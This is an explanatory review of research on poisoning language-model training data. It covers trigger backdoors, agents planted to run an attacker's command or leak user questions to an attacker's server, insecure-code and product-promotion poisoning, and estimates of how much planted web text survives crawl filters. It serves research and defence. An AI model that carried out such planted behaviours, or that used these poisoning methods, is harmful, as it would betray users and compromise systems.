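To make the poison for their main experiment, they used the open-weight model Qwen3-8B as a teacher, meaning a model whose output another model trains on. They told it to answer only in German and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. The lists contained no words, but earlier research had shown that a model can pick up another model's habits from such output if both started as the same model. Every poisoned prompt included a particular first name as the trigger. The clean examples were lists that the same model wrote for other users without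 the German instruction.

A fresh copy of Qwen3-8B trained on 5,000 poisoned lists never answered in German. With 100,000 clean lists added, the model answered in German 72% of the time when a prompt included the name, and never in the control tests. Longer training does not explain the difference, because the 5,000 poisoned lists alone still had no effect when the model trained on them for as many steps as on the full mixture. Even 100,000 poisoned lists without clean data produced German answers at most 4% of the time.

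The effect also appeared with visible poison. In another experiment, 600 poisoned examples gave obsolete bird names from a book published in 1838. Models trained on these alone answered other questions in a nineteenth-century manner no more than 10% of the time when the trigger was present. Adding 20,000 clean examples with bird names still in use raised the rate to 71.9% in Qwen3-8B and 77.3% in a smaller Google model. The increase is large, but the true rates may be lower, because Clarke and colleagues found that the language model judging the answers was lenient.

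A third experiment used examples in which an assistant cheats on small tasks to get a good score. Every training set had 970 examples, so every model trained for the same number of steps. When all the examples were poisoned, the model gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions 6.7% of the time with the trigger, close to the untrained model's 4.3%. The rate was 15.7% when only a fifth were poisoned.

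Only some clean data had this effect. The effect was strongest when the clean data had the same task and format as the poison but lacked the trigger and the planted behaviour. Replacing all the clean number lists with general instructions eliminated the German answers, while replacing half of them weakened the backdoor without removing it. In the cheating experiment, one set of general instructions raised the rate slightly, to 9.7%, and a set of mathematics problems did not raise it.

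The attack also needed a minimum amount of poison. Alongside 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German answers 18% of the time and 1,500 produced them 70% of the time. Near that minimum, more clean data did weaken the attack. With 500 poisoned lists, increasing the clean lists from 25,000 to 200,000 cut the best result from 24% to 2%. At 200,000, most batches contained no poison.

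Clarke and colleagues offer a toy model, a ridge regression, as a possible explanation. Ridge regression predicts an outcome from a weighted sum of features and penalises large weights. In their model, the outcome is the planted behaviour, and the two features are the task, such as continuing a list, and the trigger. The task and trigger always occur together in the poisoned examples, so these examples are not enough to determine which one the behaviour depends on.

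The penalty leads the model to rely on the task rather than the trigger. The task takes up most of the prompt and response, while the trigger is a single name, so a small weight on the task is enough to fit the data. The model therefore links German with number lists instead of the name, and the behaviour never appears in ordinary conversations, which contain no number lists. Clean examples break this link by showing the same task without the behaviour, which leaves the trigger as the only feature that fits the data.

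In the toy model, the share of the behaviour that carries over to ordinary conversations with the trigger is:

*L* = 1 / (1 + *c*/*n*ₚ + *c*/(*a* + *q n*_c))

Here *n*ₚ is the number of poisoned examples, *n*_c is the number of clean ones, and *q* measures how closely the clean task matches the poisoned one, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The constants *a* and *c* are the penalties on the task and the trigger, and *c* is much larger. With the team's illustrative values, *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500, a set of 5,000 poisoned examples alone transmits about 3% of the behaviour. Adding 5,000 perfectly matched clean examples raises this to 63%, and adding 100,000 instead raises it to 76%. Unrelated clean data leaves it at 3%. With only 100 poisoned examples, no amount of clean data raises it above about 6%.

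The formula reproduces the main pattern but not every result. The smaller Google model learned the German backdoor without any clean data once it had about 50,000 poisoned lists, which should be impossible under the formula. The formula also leaves out batches, which clearly mattered near the minimum.

The same reasoning may explain why the hidden-command backdoor activated on ordinary requests when clean examples were scarce. Pallakonda and colleagues tested their agents on the kind of task they were trained on. If a model links the harmful command with the task, it will run the command throughout such a test. Clarke and colleagues tested their models on unrelated conversations, which would not reveal such a link. In both cases, clean examples of the same task would help the model connect the behaviour with the trigger.

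It may also help explain why Souly and colleagues saw so little effect from clean data in their experiments on harmful requests. Each poisoned example came with a matching refusal, so the model had a clear contrast from the start, and additional ordinary instructions added little.

The same 5,000 lists failed in one dataset but worked in another, so the number of poisoned examples an attack needs depends partly on data that someone else chose. A developer who tests a suspicious batch by training on it alone could wrongly conclude that it is harmless. But the language-model experiments used only two small models, mostly with a small trainable add-on instead of full fine-tuning, and none involved pretraining. Nobody has yet shown how often public instruction datasets contain the right kind of contrast.

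### Damage to the whole model

Some attackers might want to make a model worse at everything. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, studied this kind of damage by pretraining pairs of models that differed only in whether part of the training text was corrupted. They measured how much worse the poisoned model predicted clean text, as the relative increase in its perplexity. Over the range they tested, the damage roughly followed a power law:

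damage ≈ *C* × *ε*^*a*

In this formula *ε* is the poisoning rate, and *C* and *a* are constants fitted to the results. The exponent *a* determines how quickly the damage grows. If the poisoning rate rises tenfold, the damage rises tenfold when *a* is 1 and a hundredfold when *a* is 2.

Simple theory predicts an exponent of 2. Training on clean data minimizes the model's error on clean text. A little poison moves the model away from that minimum by a distance proportional to the poisoning rate. Near a smooth minimum, error rises with the square of the distance, so doubling the poison quadruples the damage. Halder and colleagues prove that this holds whenever the error changes smoothly enough with the poisoning rate. Their measured exponents were not whole numbers, however, so real training must break one of the assumptions.

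They suggest that the cause is heavy-tailed data, in which rare examples carry much of the useful information. A strict limit on how much any one example can influence the learner discards information from rare clean examples, while a loose limit gives poisoned examples more influence. The best limit changes with the poisoning rate, and this produces a fractional exponent.

In a simplified, exactly solvable model, the exponent also depends on the amount of data for each feature the model has to learn. When data is scarce, one poisoned example can ruin the feature it affects, and more poison ruins more features. When data is plentiful, clean examples dilute the poison on every feature. In one typical setting, the exponent is 0.5 with scarce data and 1 with plentiful data, so a tenfold rise in the poisoning rate increases the damage about threefold in the first case and tenfold in the second.

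The link to real language models is less certain. It rests on assumptions about training that the team has not proved, and both *C* and *a* changed with model size and training length. The poisoning rates were also higher than in backdoor research, and Halder and colleagues warn that the law may not hold at very low rates.

Still, by this formula, the attack needs more planted documents as datasets grow. If the corpus becomes 20 times larger and the number of planted documents stays the same, the poisoning rate falls to a twentieth. With the other constants unchanged, the damage also falls to a twentieth when *a* is 1, and to less than a quarter when *a* is 0.5. To do the same damage, the attacker would have to plant 20 times as many documents. The gibberish backdoor, by contrast, kept working with 250 documents across a similar increase in clean text.

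The difference probably comes from what the model learns from the clean data. General damage affects predictions that training on clean text constantly corrects, so the proportions of poisoned and clean data matter. A backdoor depends on a cue that hardly ever appears in clean text. Most clean examples therefore neither reinforce nor contradict what the model has learned about that cue, and adding more of them does little to offset the poison. Later training on clean data can still weaken a backdoor, as the tests with Pythia showed, but only slowly.

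For the same reason, a backdoor barely affects measures of general quality. Souly and colleagues gave eight standard tests to a model with the German backdoor, and its scores were within one percentage point of the clean model's.

Many attacks fall between these two cases. AutoPoison's brand mentions had no trigger, and clean answers to similar questions showed the model how to respond without naming the brand. Alber and colleagues' false articles about vaccines likewise competed with accurate ones in the same corpus. It is less safe to assume a constant poison count for such attacks than for a backdoor with a rare trigger. Their success may depend on the poison's share of the text on the same subject, since a few thousand accurate medical articles might do much more to correct a false claim about vaccines than a million pages about football.

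## Why some planted behaviours need ten examples and others thousands

The number of poisoned examples needed to plant a behaviour can be large even if it stays nearly constant as the dataset grows, and it can differ greatly between behaviours. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor needed no more than 250 documents, while the hidden command that Pallakonda and colleagues planted never worked reliably with fewer than 750 examples. Some behaviours are harder to learn. The number also depends on how the developer trains the model, and on whether researchers test it before or after later stages of training.

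### Early results with 100 examples

In *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023) found that about 100 poisoned examples could be enough to make a model treat any text that mentioned a certain film character as positive. They fine-tuned versions of T5, an open model from Google, on roughly 500 examples from each of ten sentiment and toxicity classification datasets. They then added the character's name to negative texts from 13 classification tasks that the model had never trained on. After ten passes through data with 100 poisoned examples, a 3-billion-parameter model classified 92.8% of these texts as positive.

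Those poisoned examples were hostile texts falsely labelled as positive. With clean-label poison, mostly mildly positive texts with correct labels, 100 examples produced errors on 55.6% of the test texts, 200 on 71.6% and 400 on 77.6%. Four times as many clean-label examples still caused fewer errors than the mislabelled ones. This matches what NIST reports for image classifiers.

The length of training mattered about as much as the poison. After two passes through the data instead of ten, the mislabelled examples caused errors on only 21.4% of the test texts. Cutting the learning rate to a tenth had a similar effect.

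In a second experiment, Wan and colleagues tried to make the model produce useless output on any task when the name appeared. They used 756 poisoned examples each time and changed only how many training tasks the examples covered. When they covered two tasks, adding the name lowered scores on unfamiliar tasks by 10.6 points, hardly more than the 8.1 points a clean model lost. When they covered 36, the loss was 42.9 to 46.0 points. An attacker who wrote 756 similar examples would have concluded that more were needed, so an oracle's varied output might reduce the number required.

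### What ten examples can do

Sun and colleagues designed the PoisonForge benchmark to test much smaller amounts of poison. They fine-tuned 12 open-weight models, with 2 to 32 billion parameters, on 1,000 clean examples and ten poisoned ones. The planted behaviour had no trigger. Whenever a user asked for a poem on a given title, the model was meant to include a year, an animal, a place or a person's name. The 16 configurations combined these four categories with either a fixed word or a free choice from the category, and with either one or five mentions in each poisoned response.

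In the most effective configuration, 11 of the 12 models included the planted word in more than 70% of responses, and the highest rate was 91.5%. But the average across all configurations and models was 38.8%. An attacker who could not test the target model in advance should expect a rate closer to that average.

The details of the planted behaviour explain much of the spread. When the model had to use a fixed word, poisoned responses that mentioned it five times gave an average success rate of 57.7%, compared with 26.0% for those that mentioned it once. When the model could choose any word in a category, five mentions gave a success rate of 77.9% for years but 12.7% for people's names. The poisoned examples contained seven years, yet the trained models used 39 on average, so they had learned a general rule. With names, the models mostly repeated the few they had seen.

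Success also fell as the responses grew longer. With a single mention of a fixed word, success averaged 33.7% for responses of about 100 words, 26.0% for 500 and 11.4% for 1,000. Sun and colleagues attribute this to dilution, since the planted word makes up a smaller share of a long response. A follow-up test on one model, which kept dilution constant, suggests that an unpredictable position matters too. In the 1,000-word responses, a planted year appeared 13.2% of the time when its position in the poisoned examples varied, 45.6% when it always came near the start and 32.2% when it always came near the end.

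Other kinds of writing, which leave less room for an arbitrary word, were harder to poison. Average success was 22.0% when the model had to expand a summary into a story and 12.3% when it had to build a story around given facts.

The training method made one of the largest differences. Training a small add-on gave an average success rate of 43.1% across three models, compared with 4.7% for updating every parameter. But the full updates used a tenth of the learning rate, which may explain part of the difference. Training the models to predict the instructions as well as the responses cut average success from 38.6% to 17.7%. The same choice made Furukawa and Oprea's attack much more effective, so a training method that protects against one planted behaviour can make another easier to plant.

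None of the 1,000 clean examples asked for a poem, so the models saw no poems without the planted word during fine-tuning. Ten poisoned examples might have much less effect in a dataset with hundreds of ordinary poems. Ten were also barely enough for some configurations. In a test on one model and one of the harder tasks, doubling the poisoned examples to 20 raised the success rate in seven of eight configurations, in one case from 4.8% to 28.6%.

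*Thought-Transfer* offers a cleaner comparison between behaviours, because the team always trained the same model, Qwen2.5-14B, and again used ten poisoned examples in a set of 1,000. The examples were chemistry problems with correct answers, and the poison was in the reasoning. One version promoted a fictional textbook, which the trained model then recommended in 79% of answers about study materials. Another taught a misconception about chemistry, which appeared in 43% of relevant answers.

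The gap remained when the poison in the chemistry problems was about an unrelated subject, online privacy. The model recommended a product in 69% of its answers and repeated a misconception in 22%. The team suggests that a misconception is harder to plant because it contradicts correct information from pretraining, while a product recommendation doesn't contradict anything.

Code was even easier to poison. With 200 poisoned examples in 20,000, also 1%, the model imported the wrong software library in 98% of the relevant programs. Such programs have to import some library anyway, so the poison only had to change which one.

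### Agents poisoned in pretraining

A behaviour planted in pretraining also has to survive the developer's later training. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* with models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. They trained each model from scratch on 100 billion tokens, of which 0.1% were poison. The poison was meant to make the model respond to a trigger by issuing a command that would let the attacker run software on the user's computer. They then used only clean data to turn each model into an agent that completes requests by running commands. This took three stages: instruction tuning, training on human preferences, and reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever earns a high score when the model attempts tasks.

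Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as an oracle, wrote the poison in many styles and on thousands of technical topics. Hu and colleagues' document counts for lower poisoning rates imply about 500,000 documents at a rate of 0.1%. Nobody could write that many by hand, so a language model makes an attack of this size possible as well as cheaper.

The team compared two types of trigger. One was a kind of file path that would occur naturally in some users' requests. The other was a rare string that the attacker would have to place in something the agent reads, such as a web page. The success rates after all the clean training were:

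| Model size | Natural trigger, at least one hit in 32 attempts | Natural trigger, single attempt | Rare trigger, at least one hit in 32 attempts | Rare trigger, single attempt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 13.1% | 0.7% | 2.1% | 0.1% |
| 1.7 billion | 51.9% | 10.9% | 4.0% | 0.4% |
| 4 billion | 92.7% | 50.9% | 10.5% | 1.8% |

In the main results, a prompt counts as a success if the agent issued the command at least once in 32 attempts. Hu and colleagues argue that this measure suits the threat, because a deployed agent encounters a trigger many times and the attacker needs to succeed only once. The measure also gives much higher rates than a user would face on a single request.

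One rate doesn't convert neatly into the other. If every attempt had the same independent chance *p* of success, the chance of at least one hit in 32 would be:

1 − (1 − *p*)³²

With *p* at 1.8%, that comes to about 44%, but the measured rate was 10.5%. The hits must therefore have clustered on a small group of prompts, and most prompts never produced the command.

Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap between the triggers. The natural trigger appeared in requests to set up software, where downloading and running something is a plausible step. With the rare trigger, which appeared in a note attached to an unrelated task, the agent had to abandon what the user wanted in order to issue the command. Clean models never issued the command in either test.

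The form of the poison mattered even more than the trigger. The results above come from documents that described the planted rule in ordinary prose. When the team presented the same amount of poison as sample conversations, the largest model's success rate with the natural trigger was 3.2% instead of 92.7%. Hu and colleagues suggest that clean training easily overwrites a learned pattern of response but does not correct what the model has learned as fact.

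The experiments with fewer documents are harder to interpret because the team ran each one only once. With the rare trigger and the largest model, 50,000 documents produced at least one hit on 0.8% of prompts, while 2,500 documents produced one on 1.4%. More poison is unlikely to have weakened the attack, and the team attributes the reversal to chance. One run with 1.7 billion parameters and 50,000 documents reached 20.8%, although three runs at that size with about ten times as many documents averaged 4.0%. That run also used a smaller amount of clean text, but the other three ranged from 0.3% to 9.4%, so a single run is weak evidence of how many documents an attack needs.

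With 250 documents, the command appeared in none of five runs. Souly and colleagues' gibberish backdoor worked with that many, but they tested it without any clean fine-tuning first. The agents' command could be harder to learn or harder to retain. Hu and colleagues' tests straight after pretraining can't settle which, because the models had not yet learned the format in which agents receive requests.

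### The disagreement about model size

If larger models need less poison, attacks will get easier as developers build bigger ones. The evidence is mixed. In Wan and colleagues' sentiment experiment, the model with 3 billion parameters made more than twice as many errors as the one with 770 million. In their experiment with useless output, the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, had the smallest drop in scores, at 25.0 points compared with 36.9 for the smallest model.

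In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) tested how model size affects the learning of planted behaviours, using 24 open-weight models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. They fine-tuned each model on 5,000 examples, of which 0.5% to 2% were poisoned, and used a regression to estimate the effect of size within each family. After five passes through the data, larger models had learned significantly more of the planted behaviour from two of the three datasets. The trend for the third, a backdoor in code, was in the same direction but could have been chance (*p* = 0.13).

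Google's Gemma 2 was an exception. Its larger versions appeared to learn less from the poison than its smaller ones, even after the researchers corrected for having singled the family out because its results looked unusual. Without Gemma 2, the trend was significant for all three datasets. Bowen and colleagues mention Google's use of larger models to train smaller ones as a possible cause. They also note that the smallest version may have been unusually vulnerable, which would produce the same pattern even if the larger ones were not unusually safe.

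Sun and colleagues found no significant relation between size and success across 864 configurations. Their analysis grouped models by size without separating the families, however, and the families differ a lot. Mistral-7B, for instance, had the lowest average of all. Comparing models within a family gives a picture closer to Bowen and colleagues' result:

| Family | Average success on poems, from smallest to largest model |
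|---|---|
| Qwen 2 (3, 7, 14 and 32 billion) | 30.1%, 37.1%, 52.2%, 47.6% |
| Qwen 3 (4 and 8 billion) | 33.7%, 46.5% |
| Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion) | 41.6%, 43.8% |
| Gemma 2 (2 and 9 billion) | 38.4%, 35.8% |

Success generally rose with size, though Gemma 2 was again an exception. The smaller differences could easily be due to chance, since different samples of training data moved the averages by several points. The two studies conflict less than their summaries suggest.

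Other experiments with a fixed amount of poison also found that larger models were easier to poison. *Thought-Transfer* reports that attack success rose between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and Hu and colleagues found a steep rise between 0.6 and 4 billion. All of Hu and colleagues' main runs used the same 100 billion tokens, so the amount of training text cannot explain the rise they found. They suspect that larger models better retain a rarely seen association through later training.

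Souly and colleagues, by contrast, saw models of very different sizes learn the gibberish backdoor after similar numbers of documents. Model size may matter little for a behaviour that every model learns easily, and more when the behaviour is complex or has to survive further training. Nobody has tested this directly by planting an easy and a hard behaviour in the same range of models. The largest model in any of these experiments had 72 billion parameters, so whether the trend holds for the largest commercial models is a guess.

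### When clean training strengthens a weak behaviour

Most fine-tuning experiments test the model as soon as fine-tuning ends, but many developers then apply reinforcement learning. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that this stage can turn a planted behaviour that almost never appears into a common one, even when the attacker has no access to its data or scoring.

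One study fine-tuned two models, Qwen3-8B and Claude Haiku 4.5, on data that included a few examples of an assistant sending the user's question to a server controlled by the attacker. Afterwards the models did this at most 0.2% of the time. After ordinary reinforcement learning on clean questions, the rate rose to 40–98% on questions like those in training and 13–30% on unfamiliar ones.

The behaviour spread because the server returned correct answers. Attempts that consulted it scored higher than those in which the model worked alone, and training strengthened whatever scored well. In one run, Qwen3-8B did not contact the server during the first 144 training steps, but by step 300 it did so almost every time.

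The experiment gave the attacker several advantages. The models could reach the internet during training, the server stayed online throughout, and it had the answer to every question the team used. Lai and colleagues supplied every answer to isolate the effect, but a real attacker's server would sometimes be wrong.

The behaviour also had to be strong enough at the start. A model with less poison did not change after the same 600 steps of reinforcement learning. How much less is unclear, because the paper gives the poisoning rate in that run as 2% but elsewhere puts all the poison at less than 1% of the fine-tuning data.

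The poison counts are clearer in a related test. Here the server attached a piece of insecure code to each correct answer, and the model learned to copy it. The team then gave Qwen3-8B new programming requests and looked only at answers in which it had not contacted the server:

| Poisoned examples in fine-tuning | Insecure code before reinforcement learning | Insecure code afterwards |
|---|---|---|
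| 0 | 2% | 2% |
| 80 | 4% | 26% |
| 100 | 6% | 52% |
| 300 | 6% | 72% |

A researcher who stopped after fine-tuning would have seen almost no difference between 80 and 300 examples, and might have concluded that neither was enough. Counts measured at that point can therefore overstate how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

This applies only when the planted behaviour, or something linked to it, helps the model score well. Hu and colleagues' agents gained nothing by issuing the attacker's command, and reinforcement learning hardly changed how often they issued it in response to the natural trigger and slightly reduced how often they did so for the rare one. Other kinds of later training can also weaken a behaviour. In *Thought-Transfer*, training a smaller model on preferred answers to mathematics problems cut the planted recommendations from 60% to 51%, although it also made the model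 worse at mathematics. A count measured straight after fine-tuning could therefore be too high or too low, depending on the behaviour and what the developer does next.

A trigger also greatly reduced the number of examples needed. Lai and colleagues found that Qwen3-8B began contacting the server reliably with 40 to 45 poisoned examples when the behaviour depended on a trigger, but needed about 3,000 to reach a similar level when the behaviour was meant to occur every time. They suggest that a behaviour without a trigger has to overcome the model's strong tendency to answer directly. The number needed without a trigger also depends on later training. In another run without one, 500 poisoned examples followed by reinforcement learning raised the rate from about 2% to 97%.

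### Comparing the counts

The experiments differ in almost every respect that could affect the count:

| Study | Planted behaviour | Model | Stage poisoned | Poisoned examples | Poisoning rate | Result and measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wan and colleagues | Treating texts with a certain name as positive | T5, 3 billion | Instruction tuning | 100, with false labels | About 2% | 92.8% of negative texts called positive |
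| Sun and colleagues | Adding a certain word to poems | 12 models, 2 to 32 billion | Instruction tuning | 10 | 1% | Word present in 38.8% of responses, on average |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Recommending a textbook | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 10 | 1% | 79% of relevant answers |
| *Thought-Transfer* | Repeating a misconception | Qwen2.5, 14 billion | Fine-tuning on reasoning | 10 | 1% | 43% of relevant answers |
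| Hu and colleagues | Issuing a harmful command, natural trigger | Qwen3 design, 4 billion | Pretraining | About 500,000 | 0.1% of tokens | At least one hit in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts |
| Hu and colleagues | Issuing a harmful command, rare trigger | Qwen3 design, 4 billion | Pretraining | 2,500 | 0.0005% of tokens | At least one hit in 32 attempts on 1.4% of prompts |
| Lai and colleagues | Writing insecure code | Qwen3, 8 billion | Fine-tuning, then clean reinforcement learning | 100 | Unclear | 52% of answers to programming requests |

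Ranking the behaviours by number of examples would be a mistake, because most of these counts are amounts the researchers chose, not the smallest that would have worked. Nobody knows whether the natural trigger needed 500,000 documents, because Hu and colleagues did not test it on their largest model with any number between 250 and 500,000.

Repeated passes through the data also distort the counts. Sun and colleagues trained for six passes, so ten examples produced 60 exposures. Wan and colleagues trained for ten, so 100 examples produced 1,000 exposures. The pretraining experiment used each document once.

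The percentages also measure different things. The 92.7% for the natural trigger isn't directly comparable to the 92.8% for the sentiment attack, because it allows the agent more than one attempt. With a single attempt, it falls to 50.9%. The sentiment model only had to choose the wrong label, while the agent had to write a complete command after three stages of clean training.

The two rows from *Thought-Transfer* are the easiest to compare, because the model, dataset and number of poisoned examples were the same. The gap between 79% and 43% therefore probably reflects how hard each behaviour was to plant.

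## Measurements of how much planted web text reaches training corpora

In the experiments described so far, researchers put the poison directly into the training data. An attacker without that access has to place text on the web and hope that a crawler collects it and a developer's filters let it through. Several teams have measured parts of this route since 2023. Their figures, mostly for pretraining data, suggest that getting text into a corpus takes far more work than writing it.

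### Expired domains and Wikipedia snapshots

Some dataset maintainers publish only a list of web addresses and leave users to download the content themselves. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, studied ten such datasets of captioned or labelled images. If the owner of a listed domain stops paying for it, someone else can buy it and serve different images to anyone who downloads the dataset later.

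At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought control of at least 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M or COYO-700M, two of the larger datasets. For $1,000, the share ranged from 0.02% to 0.79% in the text of Carlini and colleagues' paper, and from 0.01% to 0.61% in its table, which includes three newer datasets. They thought 0.01% was enough to poison a model because earlier attacks on image models had often worked at that rate. In their own test, 1,000 altered images in a dataset of about 400 million made a model misclassify a chosen picture 60% of the time.

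The team also bought a few of the expired domains, returned only error messages, and counted more than 800 downloads of the datasets in six months. It checked two datasets for signs of a real attack and found none.

Volunteers usually undo vandalism on Wikipedia quickly, but developers train on periodic snapshots of the site, which preserve whatever each article contained when it was copied. The time of copying was predictable, and Carlini and colleagues estimated that planted edits could have entered 6.5% of English articles in a snapshot before anyone reversed them, with a median of 8.2% across other languages. The estimates do not account for bans or limits on how fast a user can edit, and the team thought an attacker was unlikely to reach these percentages.

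Some of these weaknesses have since become harder to exploit. After the team's warning, six of the datasets began to publish a cryptographic hash of each image, a short code that no longer matches if the file changes. Download software can then reject substitutes, but it also rejects images that websites have merely resized or recompressed. Of 2.9 million images from a 2018 dataset that were still online in 2023, only 1.1 million matched the originals. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. For Wikipedia, the team proposed copying articles in random order, or holding back each snapshot until moderators had time to undo bad edits.

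Unlike these image lists, large text corpora take most of their text from Common Crawl, a public archive that stores the pages themselves, so buying a domain later doesn't alter what the archive already holds. According to Graf and colleagues, Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3, an openly documented corpus, and Wikipedia supplies only 0.067%. To plant text in the Common Crawl portion of such a corpus, an attacker has to get it onto ordinary web pages before the crawler visits them.

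### The HALFLIFE estimate

Comment sections let outsiders add text to pages they don't own. HALFLIFE is Graf and colleagues' name for their method of estimating the inclusion probability. For planted comments, they multiplied the chances that a page accepts outside text, that the text is captured and that the page survives filtering, each counted only among pages that passed the stage before:

0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

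The team scanned 181,857 pages from Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. The software that extracts plain text from a page's code then kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Three of Dolma 3's filters removed more pages. Rules about matters such as length and repetition kept 28.8% of the remaining pages, tests for English kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the pages that passed both.

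Out of 10,000 crawled pages, about 340 have comments, 244 would still contain the planted text after extraction, and 13 (0.13%) would reach the corpus. The paper's introduction gives a slightly higher probability of 0.15%.

Souly and colleagues found that 250 documents were enough to create a gibberish backdoor. Graf and colleagues conclude from their own estimate that an attacker would have to try to poison roughly 100,000 to 1 million pages to get 250 poisoned pages into the corpus.

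The planted comments averaged 37.5 words, so 250 of them total fewer than 10,000 words, which one person could write in a few days. Trying to post comments on hundreds of thousands of pages takes much more work. Any attempt can fail at a login page or spam filter, and a moderator may notice any comment that appears. A language model would save the attacker a few days of writing but not most of the work of posting.

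Graf and colleagues had GPT-4.1 revise planted comments over several rounds, with feedback on which ones had survived filtering, but the survival rate did not rise significantly. This is probably because the filters score whole pages, and a short comment has little effect on a page's score. Pages with their original comments survived filtering 7.2% of the time, not much more often than pages with planted ones.

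### Weak points in the estimate

The 3.4% figure counts every page where the software detected comments, even if a stranger couldn't add one. In a separate count by the same team, fewer than a quarter of pages with comments let visitors post without an account. If an attacker could use only those pages, the inclusion probability would fall to about 0.03%. Because the planting was simulated, the estimate also doesn't account for a live site blocking or deleting comments. But most of the 100,000 to 1 million pages have no comments, so an attacker would have to post fewer comments than the total number of pages.

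The calculation also combines two different kinds of poison. Souly and colleagues' documents each contained several hundred random tokens, while HALFLIFE tracked short, fluent comments. Quality filters may affect the two quite differently, as may a newer step in which developers use a language model to rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training.

Graf and colleagues tested rewriting on pages that had already passed the filters. Random characters survived in 1.2% of documents, while a claim that one company was better than another survived in 65.3%. For poison meant to unlock harmful answers, the harmful content survived in 70.0% of documents, but the trigger survived in only 6.7%, and a backdoor can't form without its trigger. The count of 250 comes from a kind of poison that rewriting almost entirely removes.

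Advertisements also put outsiders' text on other people's pages, but buying them would not have added an attacker's text to the corpus. The team examined more than a million advertising slots in Common Crawl and found no text advertisements. Most slots were empty because advertisements load only when a page's scripts run, and Common Crawl doesn't run them. When the team revisited 10,000 pages with a crawler that does, most of the advertisements were in sealed frames that text extraction can't read.

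### The effect on trained models

To find out whether comments that reached a corpus would matter, Graf and colleagues pretrained models of five sizes, from 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They mixed in their handwritten comparisons of rival companies at 0.001%, 0.01% or 0.1% of all tokens, then gave each model clean instruction tuning. Without poison, the models preferred the favoured company in 51% to 57% of comparisons. The shifts below are in percentage points from a clean model of the same size:

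| Model size | Poisoning rate | Total poison, in tokens | Shift after pretraining | Shift after instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 0.01% | About 260,000 | +9.5 | +5.5 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | About 520,000 | +11.2 | +2.3 |
| 65 million | 0.1% | About 2.6 million | +18.6 | +7.4 |
| 1.3 billion | 0.01% | About 5.2 million | +18.7 | +3.3 |

The larger models trained on proportionally more text, so at the same poisoning rate their data contained more poison. After pretraining, models trained on similar amounts of poison shifted by similar amounts, even when the rates differed tenfold. This is some evidence that the absolute amount matters for planted opinions as well as for backdoors, although model size and clean text grew together and their effects could have cancelled out. The amounts were also large, since 260,000 tokens at about 50 per comparison is around 5,000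 copies, far more than 250.

Clean instruction tuning removed much of the effect, especially in larger models. At the highest poisoning rate, the smallest model kept about 40% of its shift, while the two largest kept less than 15%. Those two models kept almost none when the poison had no labels marking question and answer, which made it look most like ordinary comments. Hu and colleagues found the opposite trend in their agents, whose larger versions kept more of the planted behaviour. Graf and colleagues' largest model was tiny by commercial standards, so neither trend reliably predicts what would happen in the models most people use.

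### Planted text found in a real crawl

Some opponents of AI run crawler tarpits, which waste a crawler's time by trapping it in an endless maze of generated pages. Others run services that send crawlers fluent text and code full of deliberate mistakes. In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) searched Common Crawl for this material, which researchers could not ethically have planted themselves.

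Reddit users had named eight websites as sources of such material, and the archive held generated text from three of them. From January to June 2026, it stored 564 distinct documents from those three. Two other sites, run by the developer of one of the tools, added 4,353. Of the five named sites that yielded no generated text, one blocked AI crawlers and another built its pages in the visitor's browser, so the archive stored them without their text.

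One service generates a new response for every request, so its supply of text is unlimited, but Common Crawl stored 14 documents from it in six months. The service's operators can publish on their own site without permission, but they can't make a crawler visit more often.

Zhang and colleagues then ran samples through three public filtering recipes. These are the percentages that survived:

| Text | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
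|---|---|---|---|
| Text from the poisoning service | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Pages from a tarpit imitating web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Unfiltered web pages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |

The poisoned text was about 500 times as likely to survive C4's filters as DCLM's. Graf and colleagues' figure of 5.5% is therefore specific to Dolma 3, and an attacker who doesn't know the developer's recipe can't know how likely the text is to survive. Under FineWeb and C4, the poisoned text survived more often than ordinary web pages, mainly because most of those pages were not in English.

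Zhang and colleagues found that the filters removed text because of its format, regardless of whether it was true. In pages they built to imitate one tarpit, a single change of format cut the share that passed FineWeb's filters from 91.9% to 16.4%. Code passed most often, with the filters that the StarCoder2 project used for its training data keeping 93.6% of the service's code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from public repositories. Annotators found defects in 66.5% of a sample of the service's code. The filter test assumes that the code is already in a public repository.

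The team also checked one of its predictions against a finished corpus. Two of the crawls used for FineWeb contained 36 pages from one of the tarpits, and one of those pages appears in the released dataset. The team's reconstruction of FineWeb's filters had kept 3.0% of such pages, which predicts about one page out of 36. One page is thin evidence, but it shows that generated junk can get from the web into a released training dataset. Zhang and colleagues did not train models on the material, so they don't know whether it would do harm.

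### Instruction data extracted from the web

Developers can also build instruction datasets from web crawls. They search stored pages for questions with answers, extract the pairs, and often have a language model tidy them. To poison such a dataset, an attacker must first get a page crawled and stored, as with any corpus built from web crawls.

The 0.13% probability doesn't apply to instruction data, because it depends on filters for general web text. A search for worked answers in mathematics, for example, would discard nearly all pages with comments but might keep a planted answer on a specialist forum. HALFLIFE also counts pages rather than instruction pairs, and one page can yield several pairs or none.

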